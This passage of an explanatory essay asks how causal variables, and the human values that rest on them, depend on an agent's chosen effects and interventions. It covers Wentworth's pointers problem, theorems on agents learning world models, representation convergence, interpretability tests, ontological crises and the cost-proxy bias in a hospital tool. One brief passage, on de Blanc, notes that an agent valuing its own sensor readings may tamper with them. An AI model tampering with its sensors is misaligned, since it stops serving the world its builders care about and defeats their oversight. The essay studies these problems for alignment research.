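Another option is to accept a circular definition that is still useful. Thorell discusses a proposal by the philosopher Alex Broadbent that health may resemble colour. Wavelengths exist without us, but colour arises when our perceptual system responds to them. "Red things are those that look red to people" is circular, but it can still guide an experiment, because researchers can show people samples and record what they say. Harm could similarly be defined by how people respond to their lives. Unlike colour judgments, though, people's judgments of their own good change with information and reflection, so someone must also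 decide which responses to count.

CFL can't break the circle either. Asking it to define welfare would mean asking it to choose its own effect variable.

### Caring about things nobody will observe

Suppose two charities build wells in a distant village. A donor to either one receives the same thank-you letter:

| Charity | Chance that the donor gets the letter | Chance that the well works |
|---|---|---|
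| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |

If the effect variable is what donors will observe, the charities share a cell. Donors would still prefer A, even though none of them will ever visit the village, because they care about the state of the well, a latent variable they know about only through their model of the world.

Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. His essay *The Pointers Problem* models a person as an agent who chooses the action a that maximises

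E[u(Z) | do(a)],

where u is utility and Z stands for the variables in the person's own model. Most of these are latent. Eyes and ears receive light and vibrations, while people care about trees, cars and the happiness of other people. The agent needs only an expectation, so it never has to find out the actual value of u. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life and never learn whether it is true.

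This makes the person's values hard for anyone else to learn. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If a massacre is visible in the pictures of one world but out of shot in those of another, the system may conclude that people object only to massacres that appear in the news. Watching what people do doesn't fully solve the problem, because their choices depend on their estimates and don't reveal how much they care about people those choices will never affect.

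So far the effect account can handle this only by using the state of the well as the effect variable and giving up the idea that the person who cares will be able to check it. Someone else can inspect the well, and CFL could then group the charities' building methods by whether their wells work.

A harder case is a variable that exists only in the person's model. Wentworth asks what it would mean to satisfy someone who wants ghosts to be happy, if there are no ghosts. A helper who adopts that person's model will make false predictions, but a helper with a better model has no variable that "happy ghosts" could refer to. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the ones a person cares about, and what "correspond" means. He thinks some do correspond to something. A tree, for example, is a pattern that recurs across the Earth, so even an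 alien could learn from one tree what to expect of the next. His later work with Lorell on natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share such a variable.

When a better theory shows that a concept was mistaken, what people do next depends partly on why they cared about it. Many nineteenth-century doctors blamed cholera on foul air. When they learned that a bacterium in the water caused it, they could shift their concern from the air to the water, because the disease they wanted to prevent was real. Someone who leaves out food only to keep a ghost content has no such real outcome to pursue once they no longer believe in the ghost. They might stop leaving food, or continue out of respect for the dead. A rule for translating between models could not choose between these by itself, because the choice depends on what else the person values.

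### Which values the account covers

The account doesn't fully explain the concept of a stamp. For someone posting a letter, a stamp is whatever will get the letter delivered, so the post office settles whether an unfamiliar design counts by accepting it or not. A collector who wants stamps for their own sake can't use this test, and has to decide whether a misprint, an unissued proof or an official reprint belongs in the collection.

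We can therefore ask whether people would keep drawing a distinction if it no longer affected anything else they care about. If hemlock became harmless, people would soon stop calling it a poison. The same goes for weeds, unsafe water and most everyday words for hazards and resources, which cover much of what people want and fear from day to day. Pathologists would still record a harmless scar on the lung, though patients would lose interest in it. Many art lovers would still care whether a painting was the original. The test doesn't clearly apply to happiness or not being harmed, because these are among the interests by which we judge whether other distinctions matter.

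## Would an AI system that can act differently find different variables?

Useful variables group microstates by their effects on a chosen outcome under the available interventions. An AI system may differ from people in both its outcomes and its interventions, so it may need different variables. For example, people sort water by whether it is safe to drink because they drink it. A program that never drinks, is rewarded for something else and controls valves instead of kettles seems to need different groups. How much its variables would differ depends on how much its outcomes and interventions differ from those of people, and on whether it learns the groups that are useful to it. The definition of a causal partition does not guarantee that it will learn them.

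### A controller that tracks only cloudiness

Suppose a program runs the treatment plant's filters. Its only sensor measures cloudiness, and its only tool is a coagulant that makes silt settle out of the water. Engineers score the program on how rarely the filters clog. Cloudy water clogs a filter with probability 0.50 and clear water with probability 0.05, so the program needs only a variable with two values, cloudy and clear.

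Each value mixes safe and unsafe water, since one of the four cloudy microstates is safe to drink and so is one of the four clear ones. Nothing in the program corresponds to "safe to drink", and more data from the same sensor would not add it.

Residents might not notice at first. As long as rain brings silt and sewage together, clear water is less likely to make people ill, so a resident could reasonably treat the program's "clear" as a sign of safety. But once the program clears all the water, it leaves the germs in. This breaks the correlation the resident relied on, and the risk from clear water more than doubles.

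Better equipment does not supply the missing variable by itself:

| What the engineers change | Groups the program needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Cloudy; clear |
| Add sensors for germs and lead | Cloudy; clear |
| Also add a chlorine pump | Cloudy; clear |
| Also score the program on stomach illness | Four, by cloudiness and germs |
| Also score it on learning difficulties | All eight microstates |

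Germs and lead don't cause clogging, so the program doesn't need to track them until the score includes illness or learning difficulties. In the last row, it could work out whether water is safe to drink, because the partition into safe and unsafe water is coarser than the one it needs.

### Variables defined by control

One approach to reinforcement learning defines a causal variable as something that a policy can manipulate and that helps predict the outcome. Cloudiness meets both conditions for the original plant program. Lead fails the first because coagulant leaves it in the water. Germs would fail the second even if the program had a chlorine pump, because they don't affect clogging. The approach learns the variables and the policies together, and its developers report that it found meaningful variables in a simulated environment.

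The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, removes the chosen outcome. Empowerment is a reward that some researchers give learning programs for gaining control over their surroundings, regardless of what that control is useful for. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows, so it is high when the agent can do many different things and each has a predictable result. Suppose the reservoir is always cloudy, the program adds coagulant on a random half of days, and the coagulant always works. You can then tell from the state of the water whether the program added coagulant, so the mutual information between the action and the water's state is 1 bit. The lead level gives no information about the program's actions, so the mutual information there is 0 bits.

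Gopnik argues that an agent with a more accurate causal model necessarily has more empowerment, and that gaining empowerment improves the causal model. Part of the support comes from studies of infants. In the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, and babies as young as three months varied their kicks to make it move. In similar studies, babies kept acting even when they only glanced at the result to check that it had worked. This is good evidence that people want control for its own sake from early on, but it doesn't show that control is the only thing that shapes their concepts.

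Gopnik also concludes that, while space has the same three-dimensional structure whichever creature looks at it, there may be no single causal structure independent of agents, because many different kinds of relation support interventions. Engineers even create causal relations. A gas pedal controls a car's speed only because someone built the car that way.

If this is right, agents with different tools will learn different causal relations, but they need not disagree about any of them. Coagulant makes silt settle whether or not a household owns any. People also reason about interventions that nobody can perform. In Gopnik's example, the moon causes the tides, which means that the tides would change if someone could move the moon. An agent that models interventions it cannot perform shares more variables with other agents.

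### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can cope with enough changes to that environment. They describe the environment as a finite list of variables with causal links. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on its decision and on some of the variables. The changes can be local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing or flipping its value. They can also be mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise.

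The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that influence the utility, and that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. For almost every problem that meets these conditions, the agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, its decisions still determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can work out the best decision under any mixture of local interventions and for any utility over the same variables.

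The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes, as an invented filter problem shows. Each evening, a program decides whether to run a spare filter the next day, without knowing whether the water will be cloudy or clear. The spare costs 2.3 a day and never clogs. The regular filter costs 10 when it clogs, which happens on half of cloudy days and 5% of clear days, so it costs 5 on an average cloudy day and 0.5 on an average clear day. Running the spare is worth it if the chance of cloudy water is above 0.4, because at 0.4 the regular filter's average cost is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.3, the same as the spare's.

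An observer who knows these costs can find out from the program's decisions how rain affects the water:

1. Tell the program that heavy rain will fall with probability q and that otherwise someone will make the water clear. Suppose it starts to run the spare when q passes 0.5. The chance of cloudy water at that point is 0.5 × P(cloudy | do(rain)), which must equal 0.4, so rain makes water cloudy with probability 0.8.
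2. Tell it that there will be no rain with probability q and that otherwise someone will make the water cloudy. Suppose it stops running the spare when q passes 2/3. Then 2/3 × P(cloudy | do(no rain)) + 1/3 = 0.4, so water is cloudy without rain with probability 0.1.

The two probabilities differ, so rain influences cloudiness. The program never reported anything about rain, but its decisions would have been worse if they had not reflected both probabilities.

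The theorem takes the variables as given. The observer starts with the list of variables and the utility function, and the agent must cope with changes to the variables on that list. A different list would define different changes. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent that copes with changes to the listed variables must have information about how they are connected, not that an agent would arrive at the variables people use.

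The model also covers only variables that influence the utility, whether directly, through other variables or through what the agent observes. A program that handles every change perfectly but is responsible only for clogging, and has no sensor for germs or lead, may have no information about them. The models of programs with different goals overlap where their outcomes share causes, and broader goals increase the overlap. A program that has to predict illness and one that has to predict clogging would both need a model of rain, because rain brings both sewage and silt.

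The result is a strong reason to expect very robust systems to share causal knowledge, but it requires an agent to perform nearly optimally under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, which is demanding. Richens and Everitt tested the recovery of a causal model on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two yes/no variables and a two-way decision, so applying the result to a large AI system in the open world is an extrapolation. They expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, makes this extension.

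### Agents that pursue many goals

A second theorem concerns agents that act repeatedly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite set of states, in which each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. Suppose that for every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with

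|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one but handles goals of up to 101 steps. For an event with probability 0.01, the optimal agent's bound is 0.02, twice the probability. A very capable agent can therefore have no useful information about rare events, which may include those people fear most.

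The estimate comes from either-or goals. If an agent can aim to clear the water on either at most seven of ten attempts or more than seven, its choice shows which is more likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that is good only at immediate goals. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed some goals completely and so violated the theorem's condition. General agents are not equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives separate guarantees for each transition instead of one for the whole environment.

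Here too, the researchers supply the description of the states, and the agent observes them fully. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't observe. They also aim to recover how the environment behaves, not the model the agent uses. In the sealed machine, a program that computes with X and Y and one that computes with U and V could choose the same actions for every goal, and the method would return the same probabilities for both. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), the internal states that predictive systems learn need not have any causal or human meaning. To find out which variables a system uses, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

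### Do neural networks come to represent things alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Natural latents would be one explanation, since they are variables that agents with good predictions must share.

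A common test is the overlap of nearest neighbours. Researchers take 1,024 photographs with captions. For each pair, they find the ten photographs that an image network represents most similarly to this one and the ten captions that a language network represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten that match. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared every layer of recent networks with every layer of others and found the following:

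| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance for one pair of layers | 0.01 |
| Image network and language network, short Wikipedia captions | 0.143 at best |
| Image networks and language networks, more careful captions | Above 0.3 |
| Two language networks | About 0.5 |
| Two image networks | 0.538 at best |

An image network and a language network thus share between one and slightly more than three of ten neighbours, depending on the captions. This is far above chance, and on the careful captions it exceeds the overlap in two well-known systems trained specifically to match images with text. The two kinds of network still disagree about most neighbours.

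The size of the networks can distort such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Comparing every layer of a 24-layer network with every layer of a 36-layer one also gives 864 scores, and the best of them will look high by chance. They corrected for both effects by measuring how far the real score exceeded scores from shuffled inputs, where any similarity is accidental. For measures that compare whole representations, the apparent convergence largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

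Agreement about neighbours is weaker than agreement about variables, because a variable also needs boundaries. Two programs could agree that water with one unit of lead is more like water with two units than water with fifty, while one counts water as contaminated from two units and the other from forty. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the surviving and vanishing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it remains open why some survived and others vanished.

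The claim that better networks converge more has mixed support. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models' scores on a broad knowledge test with their similarity to an image network. The correlation was 0.66 for photographs with long, careful captions, 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and a statistically insignificant 0.26 for a third set. It was 0.73 for a science test with the careful captions, but it was not significant for school mathematics. The researchers conclude that the similarity is related to knowledge of the world that both images and text reflect, not to general ability.

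It is also unclear what the networks converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on its target. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Three clustered topically related words, but only one clustered synonyms that look different. This pattern is better explained by the models learning which words occur together in similar training text than by a shared grasp of meaning. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that a network's objective and training procedure determine which similarity tests it reliably passes. The plant program illustrates the same dependence on goals, but the hypothesis still needs testing in networks.

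Most of these networks learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, so their training data already reflect what matters to people. If a model is trained on enough medical advice, the phrase "safe to drink" will appear many times in its data, though the model has never drunk or treated water. The tests are therefore good evidence that current networks trained on human data represent many things alike, but they don't show what a network would learn from acting on the world with tools that people lack. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence in models that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored.

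### Looking for human concepts inside a network

Even when two networks represent things alike, the similarity doesn't show that either one uses a particular concept. Researchers test for this with interchange interventions, which set part of a network to the value it would have had for a different input. Suppose a network receives four symbols and has to decide whether two questions have the same answer: do the first two symbols match, and do the last two match? A researcher who suspects that the network works out the two answers separately can test this as follows:

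1. Run the network on A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network should output "different".
2. Run it on D, E, B, C, where neither pair matches, and record the part of the network that supposedly holds the answer for the first pair.
3. Run it on A, A, B, C again, but insert the recorded value. If that part really holds the first answer, the network should now output "same".

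Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the suspected algorithm predicts. A high score is evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

The score depends on a map from the network's numbers to the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to such a map. The allowed interventions matter too. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give two descriptions of one circuit for the four-symbol task. One has a variable for each pair. The other keeps the variable for the first pair and replaces the second with a variable that records whether the two answers agree. Each description translates into the other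 without loss. Which one looks natural depends on which operations count as basic, as with the choice between "contains germs" and "germs and lead match" in the water example.

A network trained on the board game Othello seems to represent the board using different variables from the ones researchers first looked for. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network to predict legal moves, then looked for an internal record of which squares were black and which were white. They needed a non-linear map to find it. When they changed this record, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions that could not arise in play. Neel Nanda later found that a linear map works if one instead labels each square by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels are more useful for predicting legal moves because the rules are the same for both sides. Anyone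 who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the network had the same information but organised it around its task.

The test shows less when the map is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted maps can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, under a few conditions. The main ones are that the network loses no information about its input from layer to layer, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the algorithm's structure fits into the network's.

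The result would let a researcher find "safe to drink" in the plant program if the program received all three sensors but was scored only on clogging. One roundabout algorithm for this task computes whether the water is safe, then whether "safe" agrees with "cloudy", and combines the two answers to recover whether the water is cloudy. "Safe" does nothing useful in this algorithm because the last step cancels it. If the conditions hold, an unrestricted map would still match the program to this algorithm perfectly.

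Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. For the four-symbol task, linear maps located the two answers in a small network's early layers but did much worse in its third, whereas flexible maps succeeded in every layer. Flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on networks with random, untrained weights. In a language task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". On this task, flexible maps reached 100 per cent on untrained language models and also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that never learned the task. However, for one algorithm, which copies the first symbol before doing anything else, none of the maps, even the flexible ones, got far above 50 per cent.

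It is more informative to know how simple a map can be and still work. As a 410-million-parameter language model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, and linear maps scored almost perfectly only when training was complete. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists. Researchers may be unable to learn it from limited data, and it may fail on new inputs. A simple map that keeps working on new inputs is therefore fairly good evidence that a network uses a concept. But some networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so the failure of linear maps doesn't show that a concept is absent.

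By this standard, researchers have found variables that people would recognise in current networks, mostly for tasks with a few clear variables that they could list beforehand. Applying these findings to concepts such as "safe to drink" in a system that acts on the world for other purposes is an extrapolation. In the plant program, replacing the germ and lead readings in one run with those from another would not change any decision about the filters.

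## Whose effects should define the variables that human values rest on?

Engineers could try to make the treatment plant's program serve residents' interests by giving it the goal of safe water. This works only if the program's variables can distinguish safe water from unsafe water.

### When one set of variables can express a preference stated in another

Let u be a function that gives each microstate the value someone places on it. A partition of the microstates can express this preference exactly if and only if all microstates in the same cell have the same value of u. The partition must therefore be at least as fine as the one that u defines.

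If each cell has such a number, all its microstates have that value of u, so microstates with different values lie in different cells. Conversely, if all the microstates in a cell have the same value of u, we can use that value as the cell's number.

The partition needs to be fine only where u changes. A resident who cares only about whether water is safe to drink has no use for cloudiness, but needs variables that separate (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) from the other six microstates. If all eight microstates are equally likely, different sensors give the following results:

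| What the program records | Chance that water is safe in each cell | Can it express "safe"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 1/4, 1/4 | No |
| Germs | 1/2 without germs, 0 with them | No |
| Germs and cloudiness | 1/2 in both germ-free cells, 0 in the other two | No |
| Germs and lead | 1 with neither, 0 in the other three cells | Yes |

Given the cloudiness, the program still can't guess more accurately than it would by always answering "unsafe", which is right six times in eight.

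The engineers could instead give each cell the average value of its microstates. With only a germ sensor, germ-free water would be worth half as much as safe water. But this average is correct only while half of the germ-free samples contain lead. If the city replaced its lead pipes, all germ-free water would be safe, but the program would still value it half as much.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

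The condition assumes that both descriptions divide up the same microstates, but a new theory may replace the microstates themselves. For example, an agent's goal may be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases where an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one.

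One solution is to define the goal by the agent's own sensor readings, which stay the same when the agent adopts a new model. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its readings may tamper with them.

His method translates the goal instead. A map φ gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities. A second map, ψ, goes from the old model to the new one. De Blanc chooses the maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. They minimise

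Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the chances of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, A₀ and A₁ contain the chances of each sensor reading, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over states. (The printed formula has an extra map in the last two terms, but the text describes this version.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best maps that his program found give the second row of this table:

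| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old location 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would expect the result in the third row, which is an easy case because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. The last row follows from the same map but is more doubtful. If the agent wanted to stand at old location 3 because it was one step from the right end, the middle of the new corridor should have no value. If it wanted to be two steps from the left end, the middle should have full value. The map can't distinguish these reasons, so it gives the middle half the value.

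The method can also reverse a goal. Suppose an agent wants a coin in a sealed box to lie heads up. It can shake the box or leave it alone, but it never sees the coin. Shaking makes both faces equally likely, and leaving the box alone changes nothing. If we exchange heads and tails in φ and ψ, every term in the formula stays the same. The translation that makes the agent want tails therefore fits the formula as well as the one that preserves its goal. Only the names of the states could distinguish the two translations here, and De Blanc deliberately ignores those names.

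He also acknowledges that the method covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and takes too much computation for large models. His program stopped at different solutions on different runs, and he reports the best of ten.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that learns its own model and then searches that model for the variable its goal describes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has no incentive to manipulate its observations because its goal refers to a variable inside the model. But if the goal is for John Smith to be healthy, the learned model may contain nothing that matches "John Smith" or "healthy".

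*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter condition for translation. It describes each model by a list of feature strengths and calls one model's features translatable into another's if a linear function, which only multiplies by constants and adds, converts the first list into the second. Any such translation satisfies the condition above, but some translations that satisfy that condition are not linear. For example, a program that records germs and lead as 0 or 1 can express "safe", yet no linear function of these two numbers equals 1 when both are 0 and equals 0 in the other three cases. A linear translation would require another feature, such as whether both contaminants are present.

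### Predicting cost instead of illness

A program can also record plenty of detail and still be built around the wrong effect. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year. In one widely used tool, the effect variable was the cost of a patient's care in the following year.

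Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied this tool at a large academic hospital, with a main sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically, and others above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctor for consideration.

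The tool was fair by the standard of its own target, cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce its use. The cost variable therefore put sicker Black patients in the same cell as healthier White ones.

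To measure the consequences, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed in the top 3 per cent:

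| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor did best on its own outcome and fairly well on the others, so a developer checking overall accuracy could have defended any of them. But the choice of predictor nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

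Optum, the company that supplied the tool, called the conclusions misleading in a statement reported by Healthcare Finance News. It said that the cost model was only one of many factors that should guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but this changed the racial makeup of enrolment little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

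More data would not necessarily have helped, because extra information can worsen predictions of the real outcome when a model is trained on a substitute for it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on crime, they are less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that includes neighbourhood may therefore rate them as the higher risk, while a model that uses only arrest records would rate both people the same.

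### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Changing the effect variable thus removed most of the measured bias in this experiment, though the figures don't show how every hospital's software now works.

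Researchers have also looked for ways to find such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool that compares candidate outcomes, and reports that the tool could identify the least biased one using a sample of 1,024 patients. A better outcome can still leave people out, since a count of chronic conditions, for example, includes only diagnosed ones. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* points out that underdiagnosis in minority groups makes their predicted spending too low, and recommends broad consultation on what spending would be fair.

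US law now covers such tools too, through a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that prohibits discrimination in patient care decision support tools. The ban took effect on May 1, 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's guide, *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A federal court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but in June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

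How actively it will do so is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* attributed the doubt to changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a separate proposal from December 2025, would remove the requirement for certified health software to provide "model cards", which are standard descriptions of AI tools. Information about what a tool predicts matters at least as much as whether it uses race, because a hospital that checked only for race would have missed the problem with the cost model.

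### Four candidates

The cost model used an effect that mattered to those who pay for care. One option, then, is to define the variables by the effect the designer chooses. A designer knows what the tool is for, can choose a target that data exist for, and can be held responsible. Cost had some justification as a target, since the care programmes aim partly to save money. But harm to others may never show up in the designer's own measurements, just as the cost model passed its test on cost. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, treat this as a problem of welfare economics, in which a policymaker cares about society's welfare and the designer has a private objective.

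The second candidate is **every affected person's effects**, combined as the product of their partitions. The best argument for it comes from the translation condition, because the product is the coarsest partition in which each person can state their preferences exactly, so nobody's concern is lost before the discussion starts. There is also a practical reason to involve these people. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that they are best placed to supply historical context and advice on ethical questions.

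The product can grow very large, and it doesn't rank anything. If one resident wants fluoride in the water and another objects, the product distinguishes fluoridated from unfluoridated water but gives the plant no reason to choose either.

**An aggregate of interests** does produce a decision, because it combines everyone's gains and losses into one value. It also gives a partition that is never finer than the product. What it loses depends on how it combines them. Suppose that two streets share a water system, and that lead could be in the pipes of either street or both:

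| Where the lead is | Harm to north street | Harm to south street | Total harm | Harm to the worse-off street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the north | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All in the south | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half in each | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The total puts all three situations in one cell. A rule based only on the worse-off street separates the third situation from the first two, but neither rule records which street is harmed. Someone also has to decide that a harm of 10 to one family equals a harm of 10 to another. Adding up the dollars a health system spends can hide such a decision, because it gives less weight to patients who receive less care.

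The last candidate is **what people would endorse on reflection**, after learning the facts and having time to think. It corrects mistakes that the other candidates would build in. A resident who believes that clear water is always safe may ask the plant to remove only silt, but would probably change that request on learning about lead. However, nobody can observe the result of ideal reflection, and different ways of informing people may lead them to different conclusions. People may also still disagree after reflection. For example, two residents can agree on what fluoride does to teeth, and one may still object to receiving it without consent.

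Every candidate has difficulty with future people and animals, for different reasons. A pipe laid today may still carry water in fifty years. Its future users can't answer a survey, but researchers can predict what lead would do to them, because their bodies will respond much as ours do. Anyone building an aggregate has to decide how much that harm counts now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm in fifty years counts for about 23 per cent of the same harm today. Some decisions also affect who will be born, so the list of people whose interests count can depend on the decision itself.

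Animals can't reflect on a proposal, but the effects on them are often measurable. Chlorine in tap water protects people from germs and can kill fish. If effects on fish count, "safe" water must be split by whether it contains chlorine. Under the designer's choice, the split is made only if the designer cares about fish, and under reflective endorsement, only if people would care about fish on reflection.

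Different candidates can serve different purposes. A plant could record germs, lead and chlorine separately for each street, as the product requires, and then use an aggregate to decide which pipes to replace first. Residents who reject the aggregate's weights could recalculate the decision from the same records. If the plant kept only the total harm, the people on north street couldn't use its records to show that the lead was in their pipes. When storage or computation limits what a system can record, someone still has to choose which people's distinctions to drop.

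### Asking the public

AI companies have begun to ask outsiders what their systems should aim for. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI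 adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The study gave the public real influence, but OpenAI selected the prompts, wrote or generated the answers and made the final decisions. It also considered changes to the highest-level rules less likely to be adopted. The 80 per cent figure is an average, so it would be the same if every participant agreed with the ranking four times in five or if four-fifths of them always agreed and the rest never did. The model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

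OpenAI lists several of these limits. Participants had to read English, judged behaviour without weighing conflicts between principles, and did not get to check the final proposals. OpenAI also notes that no single default will satisfy everyone and that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. The study's results are therefore closer to an aggregate of present preferences than to what people would endorse on reflection. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

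Ranking finished answers lets people choose among outcomes that someone else thought to include. In the hospital case, patients could have ranked lists of people selected by predicted cost without learning that the model could have predicted illness instead. To influence the variables themselves, they would have needed a say when the developers decided what the model should predict.
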